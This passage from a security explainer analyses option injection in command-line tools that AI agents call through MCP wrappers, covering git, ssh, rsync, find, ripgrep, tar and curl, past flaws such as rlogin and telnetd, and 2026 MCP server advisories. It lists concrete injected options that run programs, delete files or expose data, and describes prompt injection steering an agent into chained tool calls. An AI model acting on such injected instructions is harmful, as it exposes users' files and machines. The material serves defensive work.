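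An injected option can also reach ssh through git, which passes ssh the host name from a repository's address. A host name that begins with a dash could become an ssh option. A wrapper that only checks the first character of the address would miss it, because the address begins with `ssh://`. Git 2.53 refuses host names and repository paths that begin with a dash before connecting, but these checks don't apply to the value of `--upload-pack`.

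Two other ssh options can lead to a command running on the local machine, but only under extra conditions. `LocalCommand` runs one after ssh has connected and logged in, and only if `PermitLocalCommand` is on, which it isn't by default. `-F` makes ssh read its settings from a different file. It runs nothing unless that file contains a setting such as `ProxyCommand`, so the attacker would also need a way to put the file on the machine. A repository that the agent has just cloned could contain such a file.

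### rsync: `-e` and `--rsync-path`

rsync copies files and saves time by sending only what has changed. To copy to another machine, it starts ssh locally, and ssh starts a second copy of rsync on the server. Each of its two helper-program options replaces one of those programs. For `rsync -a notes/ backup.example.org:notes/`, they have these effects, with the remaining arguments left out:

```
Default:                      ssh backup.example.org rsync --server ...
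With -e PROGRAM:              PROGRAM backup.example.org rsync --server ...
With --rsync-path=PROGRAM:    ssh backup.example.org PROGRAM --server ...
```

rsync's `-e` (or `--rsh`) option is meant for choosing a different remote shell or giving ssh extra arguments, such as a port number. The program it names runs on the local machine before any connection is made, so the option is about as dangerous as `ProxyCommand`. rsync splits the value at spaces and runs the first word as a program, with the rest as its arguments. It does this without a shell, so shell syntax doesn't work in the value, but an attacker can name a shell as the program.

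rsync's `--rsync-path` option is the counterpart of git's `--upload-pack`. It sets the program that runs on the server, and is meant for servers where rsync is not on the search path. The program runs under the account that logged in. A shell on the server interprets the value, so it can contain several commands.

Neither option starts a program when rsync copies files within one machine, because a local copy needs no remote shell. But rsync decides whether a copy is remote by looking for a colon in the operands. An attacker who controlled two values passed to a wrapper meant for local copies could therefore start a program by putting the option in one and a colon in the other. `-e` also works with addresses that contain two colons. These normally make rsync connect directly to an rsync daemon, but if `-e` specifies a remote shell, rsync uses that instead.

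### The options compared

In the table, "at once" means the program starts before or as soon as the tool opens its connection, and needs no other option or setting.

| Option | Intended use | What it starts | Where it runs | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `git fetch --upload-pack` | Find git on a server | The named program, in place of `git-upload-pack` | The server for ssh, the local machine for a local repository | At once; no effect over HTTPS |
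| `git push --receive-pack` or `--exec` | Find git on a server | The named program, in place of `git-receive-pack` | As for fetch | At once; no effect over HTTPS |
| `git archive --exec` | Find git on a server | The named program, in place of `git-upload-archive` | As for fetch | Needs `--remote` |
| `git -c` | Change a setting for one command | Nothing directly | Depends on the setting | Changes configuration; must precede the subcommand |
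| `git clone --config` | Change a setting in the new repository | Nothing directly | Depends on the setting | Changes configuration; needs an address to clone |
| `git --paginate` | Read long output | The configured pager | Local machine | Needs a terminal; must precede the subcommand |
| `git grep -O` | Open matching files | The named program | Local machine | Needs a matching file |
| `git log --ext-diff` | Show changes in another format | The configured diff program | Local machine | Needs a configured program and a change to show |
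| `git difftool --extcmd` | View changes in another program | The named program | Local machine | Needs a difference; asks first by default |
| `ssh -o ProxyCommand` | Reach a server indirectly | The named command | Local machine | At once, before any connection |
| `ssh -o LocalCommand` | Run a command after login | The named command | Local machine | Needs a successful login and `PermitLocalCommand` |
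| `ssh -F` | Use another settings file | Nothing directly | Depends on the file | Changes configuration; needs a suitable file |
| `rsync -e` or `--rsh` | Choose the remote shell | The named program, in place of ssh | Local machine | At once, if an operand is remote |
| `rsync --rsync-path` | Find rsync on a server | The named program, in place of rsync | The server | Needs a login through a remote shell |

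## What can injected options do in find, ripgrep, tar and curl?

Agents use find to list files, ripgrep to search them, tar to pack and unpack archives, and curl to download data. Of these, find, ripgrep and tar can start another program when given certain options. They mostly work on local files, so the program usually runs on the user's machine, with no connection or login needed. The main limit on an attacker is whether the whole option fits into the one string that the model supplies.

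### The find command line is an expression

find lists the files below a starting folder that meet certain conditions. A wrapper for finding Markdown files, in which the model supplies the folder, might pass this list:

```python
["find", folder, "-name", "*.md"]
```

`-name` is part of an expression that find evaluates for each file it visits, though it looks like an ordinary option. According to *find(1)*, the manual page for the GNU version, an expression can contain tests, which are true or false of a file, and actions, which do something, such as printing the file's name. Operators join the parts, and find assumes "and" where there is none. It evaluates the expression from left to right and moves on to the next file once the result is certain. If the expression contains no action, find prints the files for which the whole expression is true.

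GNU find has only five options in the usual sense (`-H`, `-L`, `-P`, `-D` and `-O`), and they must come before the first folder. After them, find reads folder names until it reaches an argument that begins with a dash, or the argument `(` or `!`. The expression starts there. A folder name that begins with a dash therefore becomes part of the expression, and an end-of-options marker does not change that. Suppose the model supplies `-empty` as the folder:

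```
argv[0]  find
argv[1]  -empty
argv[2]  -name
argv[3]  *.md
```

find now has no starting folder, so it uses the current one. `-empty` is a test for empty files, so find prints only the empty Markdown files and exits successfully. Two things have gone wrong: the condition has changed, and find has searched whatever folder the server happened to be running in, which may not be one that the function was meant to expose.

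If the value is `!`, which means "not", find lists every file in the current folder and its subfolders except the Markdown files. That is harmless here, but a check for a leading dash would not catch it.

### What find's actions can do

People use `-delete` to clear out old logs or temporary files. It takes no argument, so it fits into a single string. Which files it deletes depends on its position in the command. In `find notes -name "*.md" -delete`, find deletes only the Markdown files, because it evaluates `-name` first. In the wrapper above, the injected value comes before `-name`, so find would try to delete everything below the current folder before testing any names. The manual warns users about this mistake, but with injection the user never sees the order.

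find's `-exec` option runs a command on each matching file, for example to change the permissions of every script in a project. find treats the arguments after `-exec`, up to a separate `;` argument, as the command and replaces `{}` with the file's name. `-execdir` does the same from the folder that contains the file. The manual recommends it over `-exec` because it avoids race conditions, in which someone changes the path to a file after find has matched it. This doesn't help if an attacker chose the command.

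An attacker can't use either action with a single injected string. If the folder is `-exec`, find takes the wrapper's own `-name` as the program to run and `*.md` as its argument, then reaches the end of the list without a `;` and reports an error. There is no form like `-exec=PROGRAM` that would hold everything in one argument. But if the function accepts a list of folders, or if the wrapper splits the model's text into words before it calls find, the attacker controls several neighbouring strings, which is enough for a complete `-exec` action. Since the starting folder itself counts as a match, find would run the command almost at once.

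`-fprint` writes the list of matching files to a file. It creates that file, or empties it if it already exists, even if nothing matches. `-fprintf` also writes to a file, but the caller specifies the format, which can include any text. This makes it more dangerous than git's `--output`, which lets an attacker choose the file but not the contents. However, both actions take the file name from the next argument, and `-fprintf` takes the format from the one after that. An attacker who controls only the folder argument and injects `-fprint` therefore gets an output file called `-name`.

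So for a wrapper like this one, the worst that a single string can do is probably to delete files.

### ripgrep: a program for every file

ripgrep, which runs as `rg`, searches whole folders for a pattern and is popular with programmers for its speed. It can't search formats such as PDF directly, because the text in them is encoded. The `--pre` option is for these cases. It names a preprocessor, a program that ripgrep runs on each file before searching. ripgrep then searches the program's output instead of the file. Debian's *RG(1)*, the manual for ripgrep 14.1.1, gives the example of a short script that calls `pdftotext`.

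Unlike `-exec`, `--pre` can carry its option-argument in the same string, after an equals sign. Suppose a wrapper searches two folders, `notes` and `docs`, and the model supplies `--pre=cat` as the pattern:

```
argv[0]  rg
argv[1]  -n
argv[2]  --pre=cat
argv[3]  notes
argv[4]  docs
```

ripgrep takes `notes` as the pattern and searches `docs` for it, starting `cat` once for every file. `cat` prints a file unchanged, so this does no harm, but the value could have named any other program. No file has to match, whereas `git grep -O` needs at least one.

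The attacker controls less with ripgrep's `--pre` than with git's `--upload-pack`, whose value can be a whole shell command. The value of `--pre` names a program, and the only argument ripgrep adds is the path of the file it is about to search. But if the program is an interpreter, it will run that file as a script, so someone who has contributed a file to the repository could supply the code. That condition is not hard to meet when an agent works on unfamiliar repositories.

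The effect of an injected option also depends on the remaining arguments. If the only one is a fixed folder, ripgrep would treat the folder's name as the pattern and have no path to search. It would then search standard input if it detects any input there, and the current folder otherwise. It never runs a preprocessor on standard input. Python's `subprocess.run` passes on the server's standard input unless the author specifies something else, so the same injected value could start a program on one installation and not on another.

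`--hostname-bin` also names a program, which ripgrep runs to get the computer's name. ripgrep can print file names as clickable links in a terminal, and some link formats include that name. ripgrep runs the program without arguments, so an interpreter would have no script to run, and an attacker would need a program that does damage by itself. Links are off by default, and ripgrep disables them when its output doesn't go to a terminal. It isn't clear from the manual whether ripgrep still runs the program when it prints no links, so anyone writing a wrapper should assume that it does.

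ripgrep's `--search-zip` (`-z`) option, which searches inside compressed files, is much less of a concern than the other two. It starts programs such as gzip, but the caller can't choose which ones. ripgrep looks for them by name in the folders listed in the `PATH` environment variable, so an attacker would first have to put a fake gzip in one of those folders.

According to Debian's documentation, no ripgrep option modifies the files it searches, so any damage would have to come from a program that ripgrep starts. But an option can reveal more than the command's author intended. By default, ripgrep skips hidden files and anything listed in `.gitignore`, where developers often list files that contain passwords or keys. `-uuu` turns this filtering off. If `-uuu` is injected as the value in `rg -n PATTERN VALUE`, where a folder is expected, ripgrep still searches for the pattern, but it searches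 the current folder with nothing filtered out (unless it detects standard input).

### tar: programs for compression, progress and extraction

tar combines files into an archive and extracts them again. It is older than most compression formats and leaves compression to separate programs. It has short options for the common ones, such as `-z` for gzip. For anything else there is `--use-compress-program`, or `-I`, which names the program that should compress or decompress the archive. tar starts the program when it opens the archive. If the program isn't really a compressor, tar will fail soon afterwards, but the program has already started.

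tar's checkpoints let users follow the progress of backups, which can take hours. GNU's *Checkpoints* defines a checkpoint as the moment before tar reads or writes every *n*th record, where a record is the block of data tar handles at once. The `--checkpoint-action` option can make tar print a message, print a dot, pause or, with the action `exec`, run a command at each checkpoint. It works without `--checkpoint`, which sets the interval, because tar defaults to a checkpoint at every tenth record. Records are normally 10 KiB, so an attacker who can inject only `--checkpoint-action` needs an archive of roughly 100 KiB or more for the command to run. An attacker who can inject a second value could use `--checkpoint` to set a shorter interval.

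Tar's `--to-command` option sends the contents of each extracted file to a program instead of saving them to disk, which is useful for checking or importing the files in a large archive without unpacking it first. According to GNU's *Writing to an External Program*, tar runs the command once for each regular file. The option only affects extraction. If the attacker also supplied the archive, they control the program's input.

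These options give an attacker more control than ripgrep's `--pre` because their value can include arguments for the program. GNU's *Running External Commands* (2023) explains that tar splits the value into words, much as a shell does, and treats the first word as the program and the rest as its arguments. Tar has done this since version 1.27 (2013), according to GNU's *NEWS* changelog. A single injected string can therefore contain the tar option, the program and its arguments.

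*tar(1)* lists a few more options that name programs. `--info-script` runs a program at the end of each tape, which is unlikely to matter for an ordinary archive on disk. `--rsh-command` replaces the program that connects to another machine, but tar uses it only if the archive's name contains a colon, much like `-e` in rsync. Development notes from GNU (2023) also describe `--set-mtime-command`, which runs a program for each file tar adds to an archive to work out the file's date.

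Whether an injected tar option works depends partly on whether the wrapper is creating or extracting an archive. If it is creating one and the option replaces the only file name, tar stops because it won't create an empty archive. Extraction is more exposed because tar doesn't require a file name. In `tar -xf notes.tar VALUE`, the value should name one file to extract, but if it is read as an option, tar extracts the whole archive with that option in effect.

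The tar option `--directory`, or `-C`, makes tar change to another folder before it does anything, and people often use it to choose where to unpack an archive. If an injected value is `--directory=/tmp/scratch`, tar unpacks everything there. An attacker who supplied the archive could choose a more sensitive folder and replace files in it, because tar overwrites existing files of the same name by default.

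tar's `--remove-files` option deletes files after adding them to an archive, so that users can move files rather than copy them. This is less serious than find's `-delete` because the archive still contains the files' contents, unless the wrapper treats the archive as temporary and deletes it.

### Options inside a tar file list

tar can also read options from a file. With `-T`, or `--files-from`, it takes the names of the files to archive from a list, usually one that another program has produced. GNU's *Reading Names from a File* explains that tar removes the spaces around each line and, if the result begins with a dash, treats it as an option. The purpose is to let a list switch folders partway through. This example uses a scratch file:

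```
$ cat list.txt
-C/tmp
scratch.txt
$ tar -cf notes.tar -T list.txt
$ tar -tf notes.tar
scratch.txt
```

tar read `-C/tmp` as an option, changed to `/tmp` and added `scratch.txt` from there. The wrapper's own command line contained nothing unusual.

How much harm a line in a file list can do depends on the version of tar. Before 2006, tar recognized only `-C` in a list. Version 1.15.90, released in February 2006, began to accept any valid option, according to GNU's release notes, so a line could also name a program to run. Version 1.33, released in January 2021, restricted lists to options that affect which files are selected. The current manual still says that a list can contain any option, but that sentence seems to predate the change.

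GNU's *Position-Sensitive Options* lists the options that are still allowed. They include `-C` and various kinds of `--exclude`, but none that starts a program. With `-C`, a list can still bring files from outside the project into an archive that the agent then uploads or shares. An `--exclude` line can leave files out of a backup, and the user may not notice until they need them.

An attacker may be able to add such a line just by naming a file. If a wrapper archives a repository's files using the list from `git ls-files`, a file whose name begins with a dash becomes a line that begins with a dash. A list from `find .` doesn't have this problem, because every name in it begins with `./`. tar also has an option, `--verbatim-files-from`, that makes it treat every line as a file name.

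### curl: files and data instead of programs

curl transfers data to and from servers. It makes its own connections, and it has no option that names a program to start, so there is no equivalent of `--pre` or `ProxyCommand`. The closest is `--engine`, which selects a cryptographic engine for the OpenSSL library. In builds that support this, curl can load an engine from a file, and the code in that file runs inside curl. An attacker would have to get the file onto the machine first.

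The more likely harm comes from what curl reads and writes. `-o`, or `--output`, saves the response to a file instead of printing it. The file name can directly follow the short option, as in `-o/tmp/scratch.txt`, so both fit into one string. If this string replaces the only address in `curl -s VALUE`, curl stops with an error because it has nothing to fetch. The injection works when an address remains, for example in a function that accepts a list of addresses. If that address belongs to a trusted server, the attacker can choose which file to overwrite, but can choose its new contents only by supplying an address too.

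`-K`, or `--config`, can supply the missing address from a file. The copy of curl's manual published by Sortix, a small operating system, describes the option's value as a text file from which curl reads arguments. A sample file in an older copy from Sortix sets an address to fetch, a file for the output and the name curl gives the server. A single `-K` can therefore bring in everything else that an attack on curl needs, if a file with the right contents is already on the machine. As with `-F` in ssh, a repository that the agent has just cloned could contain such a file.

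curl can also send local files. `-T`, or `--upload-file`, uploads a file to a server, and `-d`, which sends form data, can take the data from a file if the name follows an `@`. Injecting one of these into a command with a fixed address sends the file to the server that the wrapper's author chose, which usually doesn't help the attacker. To receive the data, the attacker has to control the address as well, through a second value or a `-K` file.

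A function that fetches any address the model gives it can also expose local files, even without an injected option. The curl manual (2021) lists FILE among the supported protocols, so curl reads a file on the local machine when the address begins with `file://`. Checking for a leading dash doesn't prevent this.

### Four kinds of effect

The options in these four tools, and those in git, ssh and rsync, have four main effects:

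- **Immediate execution.** The tool starts a program of the attacker's choice during the same call. `--pre` does this, as does `ProxyCommand` in ssh.
- **Execution after a file write.** The attacker first gets chosen contents into a file, and a program later runs that file or reads its settings from it. The file could be a shell's start-up file or a git configuration. It could also be ripgrep's own configuration file, if the user has set one up, since a line in it can contain `--pre`.
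- **File damage.** The tool deletes a file or replaces its contents with something useless to the attacker, as `git diff --output` did.
- **Disclosure.** The tool reads data that the function was not supposed to expose, or sends it somewhere.

An option can belong to more than one group. For example, `curl -o` can damage a file whatever the response contains, and it can also lead to execution if the attacker can influence the response. In the table, "one string" means that the option and any value it requires fit into a single argument.

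| Option | Main effect | One string | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find -exec`, `-execdir` | Immediate execution | No | Several neighbouring arguments |
| `rg --pre` | Immediate execution | Yes | A pattern left on the command line and a file to search |
| `rg --hostname-bin` | Immediate execution | Yes | A program that does harm without arguments |
| `tar --use-compress-program` | Immediate execution | Yes | When creating an archive, a file name left on the command line |
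| `tar --checkpoint-action` | Immediate execution | Yes | An archive of roughly 100 KiB or more |
| `tar --to-command` | Immediate execution | Yes | An extraction with at least one regular file |
| `find -fprintf` | Execution after a file write | No | Three neighbouring arguments |
| `tar --directory` | Execution after a file write | Yes | An extraction from an archive the attacker supplied |
| `curl -o` | Execution after a file write, or file damage | Yes | An address left on the command line; control of the response for execution |
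| `find -delete` | File damage | Yes | Nothing |
| `tar --remove-files` | File damage | Yes | An archive being created, with a file name left |
| `curl -T` | Disclosure | Yes | An address the attacker controls |
| `rg -uuu` | Disclosure | Yes | A pattern left, and a way to see the results |
| `curl -K` | Depends on the file | Yes | A file with suitable settings |

### What a single argument can reach

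An attacker who controls one argument can start a program through ripgrep or tar in many wrappers. They can delete files through find but can't complete an `-exec` action. They can't make curl send a file to a new address without a file that is already in place.

One string usually holds one option, though short options can share a dash. In tar, for example, `-vkp` is three options, and the last option in such a group can take a value. So an attacker who controls only one string can combine a few simple settings with one option that serves the attack, but can't pass two long options, which is why the 100 KiB condition on `--checkpoint-action` applies to that attacker.

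The injected option also replaces an operand, which is then missing from the command. Sometimes the tool uses a default, as find does with the current folder, and sometimes it takes the next operand instead, as ripgrep does when the pattern is missing. If it can do neither, it stops with an error, often before the option has had any effect. Wrappers with several fixed operands are therefore easier to attack this way than wrappers with none.

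The output of `rg -uuu` goes back to the model, not to the attacker, who also needs a way to get it out, such as a function that sends messages or fetches web pages.

An agent can make many calls in one session, however, and a prompt injection can contain instructions for several of them in order. One call can write the script that ripgrep's `--pre` runs in the next, or the settings that `curl -K` loads. The first call doesn't have to involve option injection, since many agents have an ordinary function for writing files. It is safer for a wrapper's author to assume that the attacker can put a file in the project folder, and to treat every option in the table that needs only such a file as if it could run a program or send data straight away.

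## Was this known before AI agents, and what do agents change?

Option injection was public knowledge by 1994, when it let strangers log in to some IBM and Linux machines as the administrator. Similar flaws later appeared in web servers, shell scripts and version control programs. In January 2026, one appeared in almost the same place as the 1994 flaw.

### A user name in 1994

rlogin lets a user log in to another machine over a network. On that machine, a server program called rlogind accepts the connection and starts `login`, which normally asks for a password. If rlogind has already confirmed who the user is, it puts `-f` before the user name, and `login` skips the password. UC Davis' *rlogin, login -f option* gives the two command lines, shown here for a user called `alice`:

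```
Identity confirmed:       login -p -h HOST -f alice
Identity not confirmed:   login -p -h HOST alice
```

The person connecting chose the name. If they gave `-falice`, it went into the second line as a single argument, and `login` read it as `-f` with `alice` attached, just as grep reads `-C3`. The caller was then logged in as alice without a password. Giving `-froot` logged them in as root, the administrator's account, with control of the whole machine. rlogind started `login` directly, without a shell, and passed each value as one argument.

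CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to security flaws, warned users of Linux and AIX 3, IBM's version of Unix. For Linux, it recommended a `login` that accepts `-f` and the user name only as separate arguments. Because rlogind passed the name as one argument, a caller could no longer supply both. Some people had posted wrapper programs for `login` as a stopgap, but CERT/CC found that none it reviewed solved the whole problem.

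People disagreed about which program was at fault. In *Re*, a message to the Bugtraq security mailing list, irvdwijk (1994) blamed `login` but accepted that programs that start it without checking the name could also be at fault. Today, someone who writes a wrapper for git or find can usually fix only the wrapper.

### The same flaw in 2007 and 2026

Telnet does much the same job as rlogin, and its server program, telnetd, also starts `login`. A telnet client can send the user name in the `USER` environment variable. According to CERT/CC's *Sun Solaris telnet authentication bypass vulnerability* (2007), telnetd in Sun's Solaris 10 passed this value to `login` without checking it properly, and a worm was already exploiting the flaw.

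The 2026 case, CVE-2026-24061, is in the telnetd of GNU InetUtils, a collection of network programs. Josefsson's *GNU InetUtils Security Advisory* (2026) reproduces the template telnetd used to build the `login` command. If telnetd had confirmed the user's identity, it added `-f` and the user's name. Otherwise it added whatever the client had sent in `USER`.

telnetd didn't use a shell either, but it split the finished line at spaces before starting `login`, as Ducklin (2026), in *Re*, a reply to the advisory, pointed out. A user name of `-f alice` therefore became two arguments:

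```
login -p -h HOST -f alice
```

telnetd produced this same command line for a user it had already identified, so `login` could not distinguish the two cases. The 1994 fix didn't help, because it only worked if the user name stayed a single argument.

A change in March 2015 introduced the flaw, which remained for nearly eleven years, in every release from 1.9.3 to 2.7. GCVE (2026) classifies it as CWE-88, argument injection. The advisory came out on 20 January 2026. GreyNoise's *2026-01-14* (2026) reports that the first attacks came a day later and that CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 26 January. Debian's *CVE-2026-24061* lists fixed packages for the stable and development versions.

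The maintainers' patch cleans every variable in the template, not just `USER`, including the client's host name, which telnetd looks up over the network and which an attacker might also be able to influence. According to release notes published by Openwall (2026) in April, the maintainers later made telnetd ignore all environment variables from the client unless the administrator allows them, because many others could also give an attacker extra privileges.

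### PHP-CGI: a web address as a command line

CGI is a standard way for a web server to start another program that produces a page. The query is the part of a web address after the question mark. According to *CGI Version 1.1* (Robinson and Coar, 2004), if the query contains no equals sign, the server should split it at the plus signs and pass the words to the program as arguments. To guard against shell injection on Unix, the server puts a backslash before any character that a shell would interpret, but this leaves a leading dash unchanged.

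PHP is a programming language for websites, and its CGI program, php-cgi, read these arguments as its own options. *PHP-CGI query string parameter vulnerability* (Orlando, 2012) gives the example of `-s`, which prints a page's source code. Anyone could add `?-s` to an address and read code that was supposed to stay on the server. Other options let an attacker run code. A Dutch team, De Eindbazen, noticed the flaw during a hacking contest in January 2012, and Softpedia's *PHP CGI Code Execution Flaw from 2004 Leads to Code Disclosure* traces it to 2004.

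PHP's first patch ignored the arguments if the query began with a dash and contained no equals sign. A commenter on the bug record, PHP's *VU#520827* (2012), pointed out that a query could start with a plus sign followed by a dash. The plus sign stands for a space, and some sites started php-cgi through a shell script that split the arguments again, so the space could disappear before php-cgi looked for options. The commenter suggested refusing a dash anywhere in the query, but a PHP developer replied that this would break ordinary addresses such as `?top-40`. Versions 5.3.13 and 5.4.3 contained a more complete fix.

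That fix held until DEVCORE's *Security Alert* (2024) described a way around it on Windows. With some language settings, including Chinese and Japanese, Windows can convert a hyphen-like character into an ordinary hyphen when it passes arguments to a program. PHP checked the query before this conversion, so it found no leading hyphen. PHP fixed this in versions 8.1.29, 8.2.20 and 8.3.8. Both bypasses worked because the check and the option parser processed different text, so a check has to examine the value in the form the tool will receive.

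### Files with names like options

When a user types `*` in a command, the shell replaces it with the names of the files in the current folder. If one of those names begins with a dash, the tool may read it as an option. A file called `--help` shows this harmlessly in an empty scratch folder:

```
$ touch ./--help notes.txt
$ ls *
Usage: ls [OPTION]... [FILE]...
```

(The rest of the usage message follows.) The user typed nothing unusual, and the attacker never touched the command. Creating a file was enough.

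Juranic (2014), in *Back To The Future*, demonstrated option injection by running `rm *` in a folder that contained a file called `-rf`. `rm` deletes files, and the options `-rf` make it delete folders as well, without confirmation. `rm` treated the file's name as options, so it deleted everything except that file. Juranic had asked 20 experienced administrators and security specialists about the danger, and only two knew of it.

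Others were unimpressed. Zalewski (2014), in *Re*, a reply on the Full Disclosure mailing list, said that people had been writing about the problem for one or two decades and that the behaviour was very unlikely to change. Vissarionov (2014), in another reply titled *Re*, joked that the obvious answer was to remember `--`, the end-of-options marker. Both had a point, but Juranic's small sample suggests that most of the people who needed the advice had not heard it.

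### Host names passed to ssh

On 10 August 2017, the version control projects git, Mercurial and Subversion released fixes for the same flaw. Each program passed ssh the host name from a repository's address, so a name starting with a dash could inject the ssh option `ProxyCommand`, which runs a command on the user's machine.

The victim did not have to type the address. Hamano (2017), in *[ANNOUNCE] Git v2.14.1, v2.13.5, and others*, explains that an attacker could put the address in `.gitmodules`, a file that lists other repositories a project includes. Git would use it if someone cloned the project together with those repositories. Subversion has a similar feature, and Apache Subversion's *Arbitrary code execution on clients through malicious svn+ssh URLs* warns that the address could come from a malicious server, a proxy, or another user of an honest server. Even people who only used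 Subversion over HTTP were at risk, because the attacker's address made Subversion run ssh.

git began to refuse host names with a leading dash, and Hamano expected this to affect no real user. Subversion decodes the host name first, then refuses a leading dash and any character outside a short allowlist. It also puts the end-of-options marker before the name, although PuTTY, a common ssh client on Windows, ignores the marker.

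At least two other programs had the same flaw. Leininger (2017) reported it in CVS, an older version control program, in *CVS and ssh command injection (see CVE-2017-1000117, etc.)*. Haskell Security Advisories' *git-annex command injection via malicious SSH hostname* (2023) describes the flaw and its repair in git-annex, which manages large files with git. git-annex now has a separate data type for ssh host names that cannot hold a value with a leading dash. Every function that starts ssh requires that type, so the protection is harder to forget than a check before each call.

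### Web forms, repository files and models

In all these cases, a value from outside reached a tool that parsed it for options. A model is another source of such values. It differs from the older sources mainly in that more people can influence a value and its form is less restricted.

| | Web form | Repository file | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the value | Anyone who can send a request | Anyone who can change the file, or the server that supplies it | The user and the model, and possibly the author of any text the model reads |
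| What limits its form | Checks on the server | The file's format and checks in the program that reads it | The function's schema and checks in the wrapper |
| Who might notice the value | An administrator reading the server's log | Someone reviewing the change | The user, if the client shows the call |
| Who sees the final argv | Normally nobody | Normally nobody | Normally nobody |

A web form may offer only a menu of choices, but an attacker can send a request without using the form, so the server has to check the value itself. Web programmers have had this advice for decades. Robinson and Coar tell programmers to validate data from the client before using it in system calls or commands, whether a bad value comes from an attack or an honest mistake.

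A repository file's format can hinder an attacker. According to the git-annex advisory, the way the program parses addresses may prevent some attacks. Reviewers can also read the file before accepting a change, but they see an address or a hash, not the command line it will end up in. In git-annex, an attacker could hide the address by storing it in a branch that the program manages.

When a model supplies the arguments, the schema often accepts any string. The model may refuse an instruction that looks malicious, which helps, but the wrapper can't detect whether it has. A user who approves dozens of calls an hour probably won't notice that one odd-looking search pattern is an option.

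### Is an agent a special case?

One view is that agents don't make option injection a new problem. A program receives the same argument vector whether a value came from a web form or a model, so the same check works for both. The first check in the mcp-server-git fix rejects values that start with a dash, the same check git had adopted for host names eight years earlier. An agent can even be harder to attack than a web server. Anyone could send a request directly to php-cgi, but a prompt injection has to reach the model and then cause it to make the tool call the attacker needs.

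This view is right about the fix, but the history of `login` shows that a known fix does little by itself to prevent the flaw from recurring. The danger of passing an unchecked name to `login` was public in 1994, yet telnetd acquired the flaw in 2015. Many tool-server developers are wrapping tools they know only as users, and they can easily repeat the mistake.

The other view is that agents make an old flaw much easier to reach. In the 2017 cases, the value followed a fixed route from an address in a file to one argument of ssh, and a programmer could find that route by reading the code. In an agent, the model can copy text from anywhere into any parameter, so a sentence on a web page can become a branch name for git or a starting folder for find. If an agent reads five kinds of text and its functions have 20 text parameters in total, there are 100 possible routes, and each new tool server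 adds more.

An attacker can also combine functions, for example by using one call to write a script and the next to run it. Some of Juranic's earlier attacks also needed two files, one whose name was an option and another that contained a script. But that attacker already had permission to create files in the folder, whereas a prompt injection can use the agent's permissions. A wrapper's developer can't rule out such combinations, because the user decides which other tool servers to install.

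The argument that agents widen exposure to option injection is based on how agents work, not on recorded attacks. Attackers were using the telnetd flaw within a day, while CISA had listed no exploitation of the `git_diff` flaw when it assessed that flaw in December 2025, only a day after it became public. Such an early assessment makes the comparison weak, but it is still a reason not to assume that agents are already the main target.

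Even so, once a model supplies the input values, a small script that was safe when only its author used it needs the same checks as a public web form.

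## Which other agent tools have had the flaw, and how common is it?

In 2026, four other projects that let agents run command-line tools had advisories for option injection or a similar flaw. Three are MCP servers. mcp-ssh runs commands on other machines, and mcp-server-kubernetes manages a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run programs in containers. git-mcp-server works with git repositories and is separate from Anthropic's mcp-server-git. The fourth project, CAI (Cybersecurity AI), is a framework for building agents that do security work.

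There is no good estimate of how common the flaw is, because surveys of MCP servers either count it together with shell injection or don't look for it.

| Project and advisory | Faulty code | What an attacker could do | Repair | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mcp-ssh, GHSA-p4h8-56qp-hpgv | Puts a host alias where ssh looks for options | Run a program on the user's machine | End-of-options marker, allowlist, check for known hosts | 1.3.5 |
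| mcp-server-kubernetes, CVE-2026-39884 | Builds a command string and splits it at spaces | Open a private service to the network, or reach another part of the cluster | List of arguments | 3.5.0 |
| git-mcp-server, CVE-2026-85626 | Passes revisions to git without checking for a leading dash | Write files outside the repository | None listed | None listed |
| CAI, CVE-2026-25130 | Puts a free-text parameter for extra arguments into a shell command | Run a program on the user's machine | A patch in the source code | None listed |

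### Strings passed on unchecked

In mcp-ssh, the vulnerable parameter was `hostAlias`, the short name under which a user has saved a server in ssh's settings. The code passed it unchecked to ssh or to scp, which copies files. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Argument Delimiters in a Command ('Argument Injection')*, which reproduces the advisory, lists what an attacker could reach by starting a program this way, including ssh keys, browser cookies and the credentials of other MCP servers. The attack also bypassed mcp-ssh's own protection for passwords stored in `# @password:` annotations.

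The repair adds an end-of-options marker, checks for a leading dash, and requires every alias to appear in the user's ssh configuration or list of known hosts. The last requirement is much like the revision lookup in the repaired `git_diff`. It also prevents the model from connecting to an attacker's machine that has an ordinary name, which the other two measures would miss.

git-mcp-server made the same mistake with the `ref` and `object` parameters of `git_log`, `git_diff` and `git_show`, according to VulnCheck. All three functions sound as if they only read, so a user might well approve such a call without looking at the values. The record came out on 4 September 2026, more than eight months after the advisory for the same mistake in mcp-server-git.

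No fix for git-mcp-server appears in the public records. VulnCheck's advisory lists every version up to 2.15.3 as affected and no version as fixed, as does its machine-readable record, last changed on 6 September. beam's *Is cyanheads/git-mcp-server still actively maintained?* (2026), a page from a service that tracks open-source projects, gave 24 August as the date of the latest commit when it was checked in October. If that is right, the maintainers had not changed the code in the weeks after the flaw became public. Users should assume that 2.15.3 is vulnerable and look for a later release that mentions the CVE number. It would be sensible to turn off the three functions until then.

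### A value with a space in it

mcp-server-kubernetes works through kubectl, the standard command-line tool for Kubernetes. Its `port_forward` function connects a port on the user's machine to a program in the cluster, for example so that a developer can query a database there. Slightly shortened, the faulty code looked like this:

```javascript
let command = `kubectl port-forward -n ${namespace}`;
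command += ` ${resourceType}/${resourceName} ${localPort}:${targetPort}`;
const [cmd, ...args] = command.split(" ");
spawn(cmd, args);
```

The last line passes a list and doesn't use a shell. But the line before it makes that list by splitting the text at every space, so a value that contains a space becomes two arguments. If the model gives `my-database --help` as the resource name, kubectl receives this:

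```
argv[0]  kubectl
argv[1]  port-forward
argv[2]  -n
argv[3]  production
argv[4]  pod/my-database
argv[5]  --help
argv[6]  5432:5432
```

The value begins with a letter, so a check for a leading dash would have accepted it. telnetd had the same problem with user names.

GCVE's *MCP Server Kubernetes has an Argument Injection in port_forward tool via space-splitting* (2026) describes two effects, neither of which involves starting a program. By default, `kubectl port-forward` accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but an added option can expose the port and the database behind it to the whole network. An attacker can also add a second `-n`, the option that selects a namespace (a named division of a cluster). kubectl uses the last `-n` it receives, so the call goes to a different namespace from the one intended.

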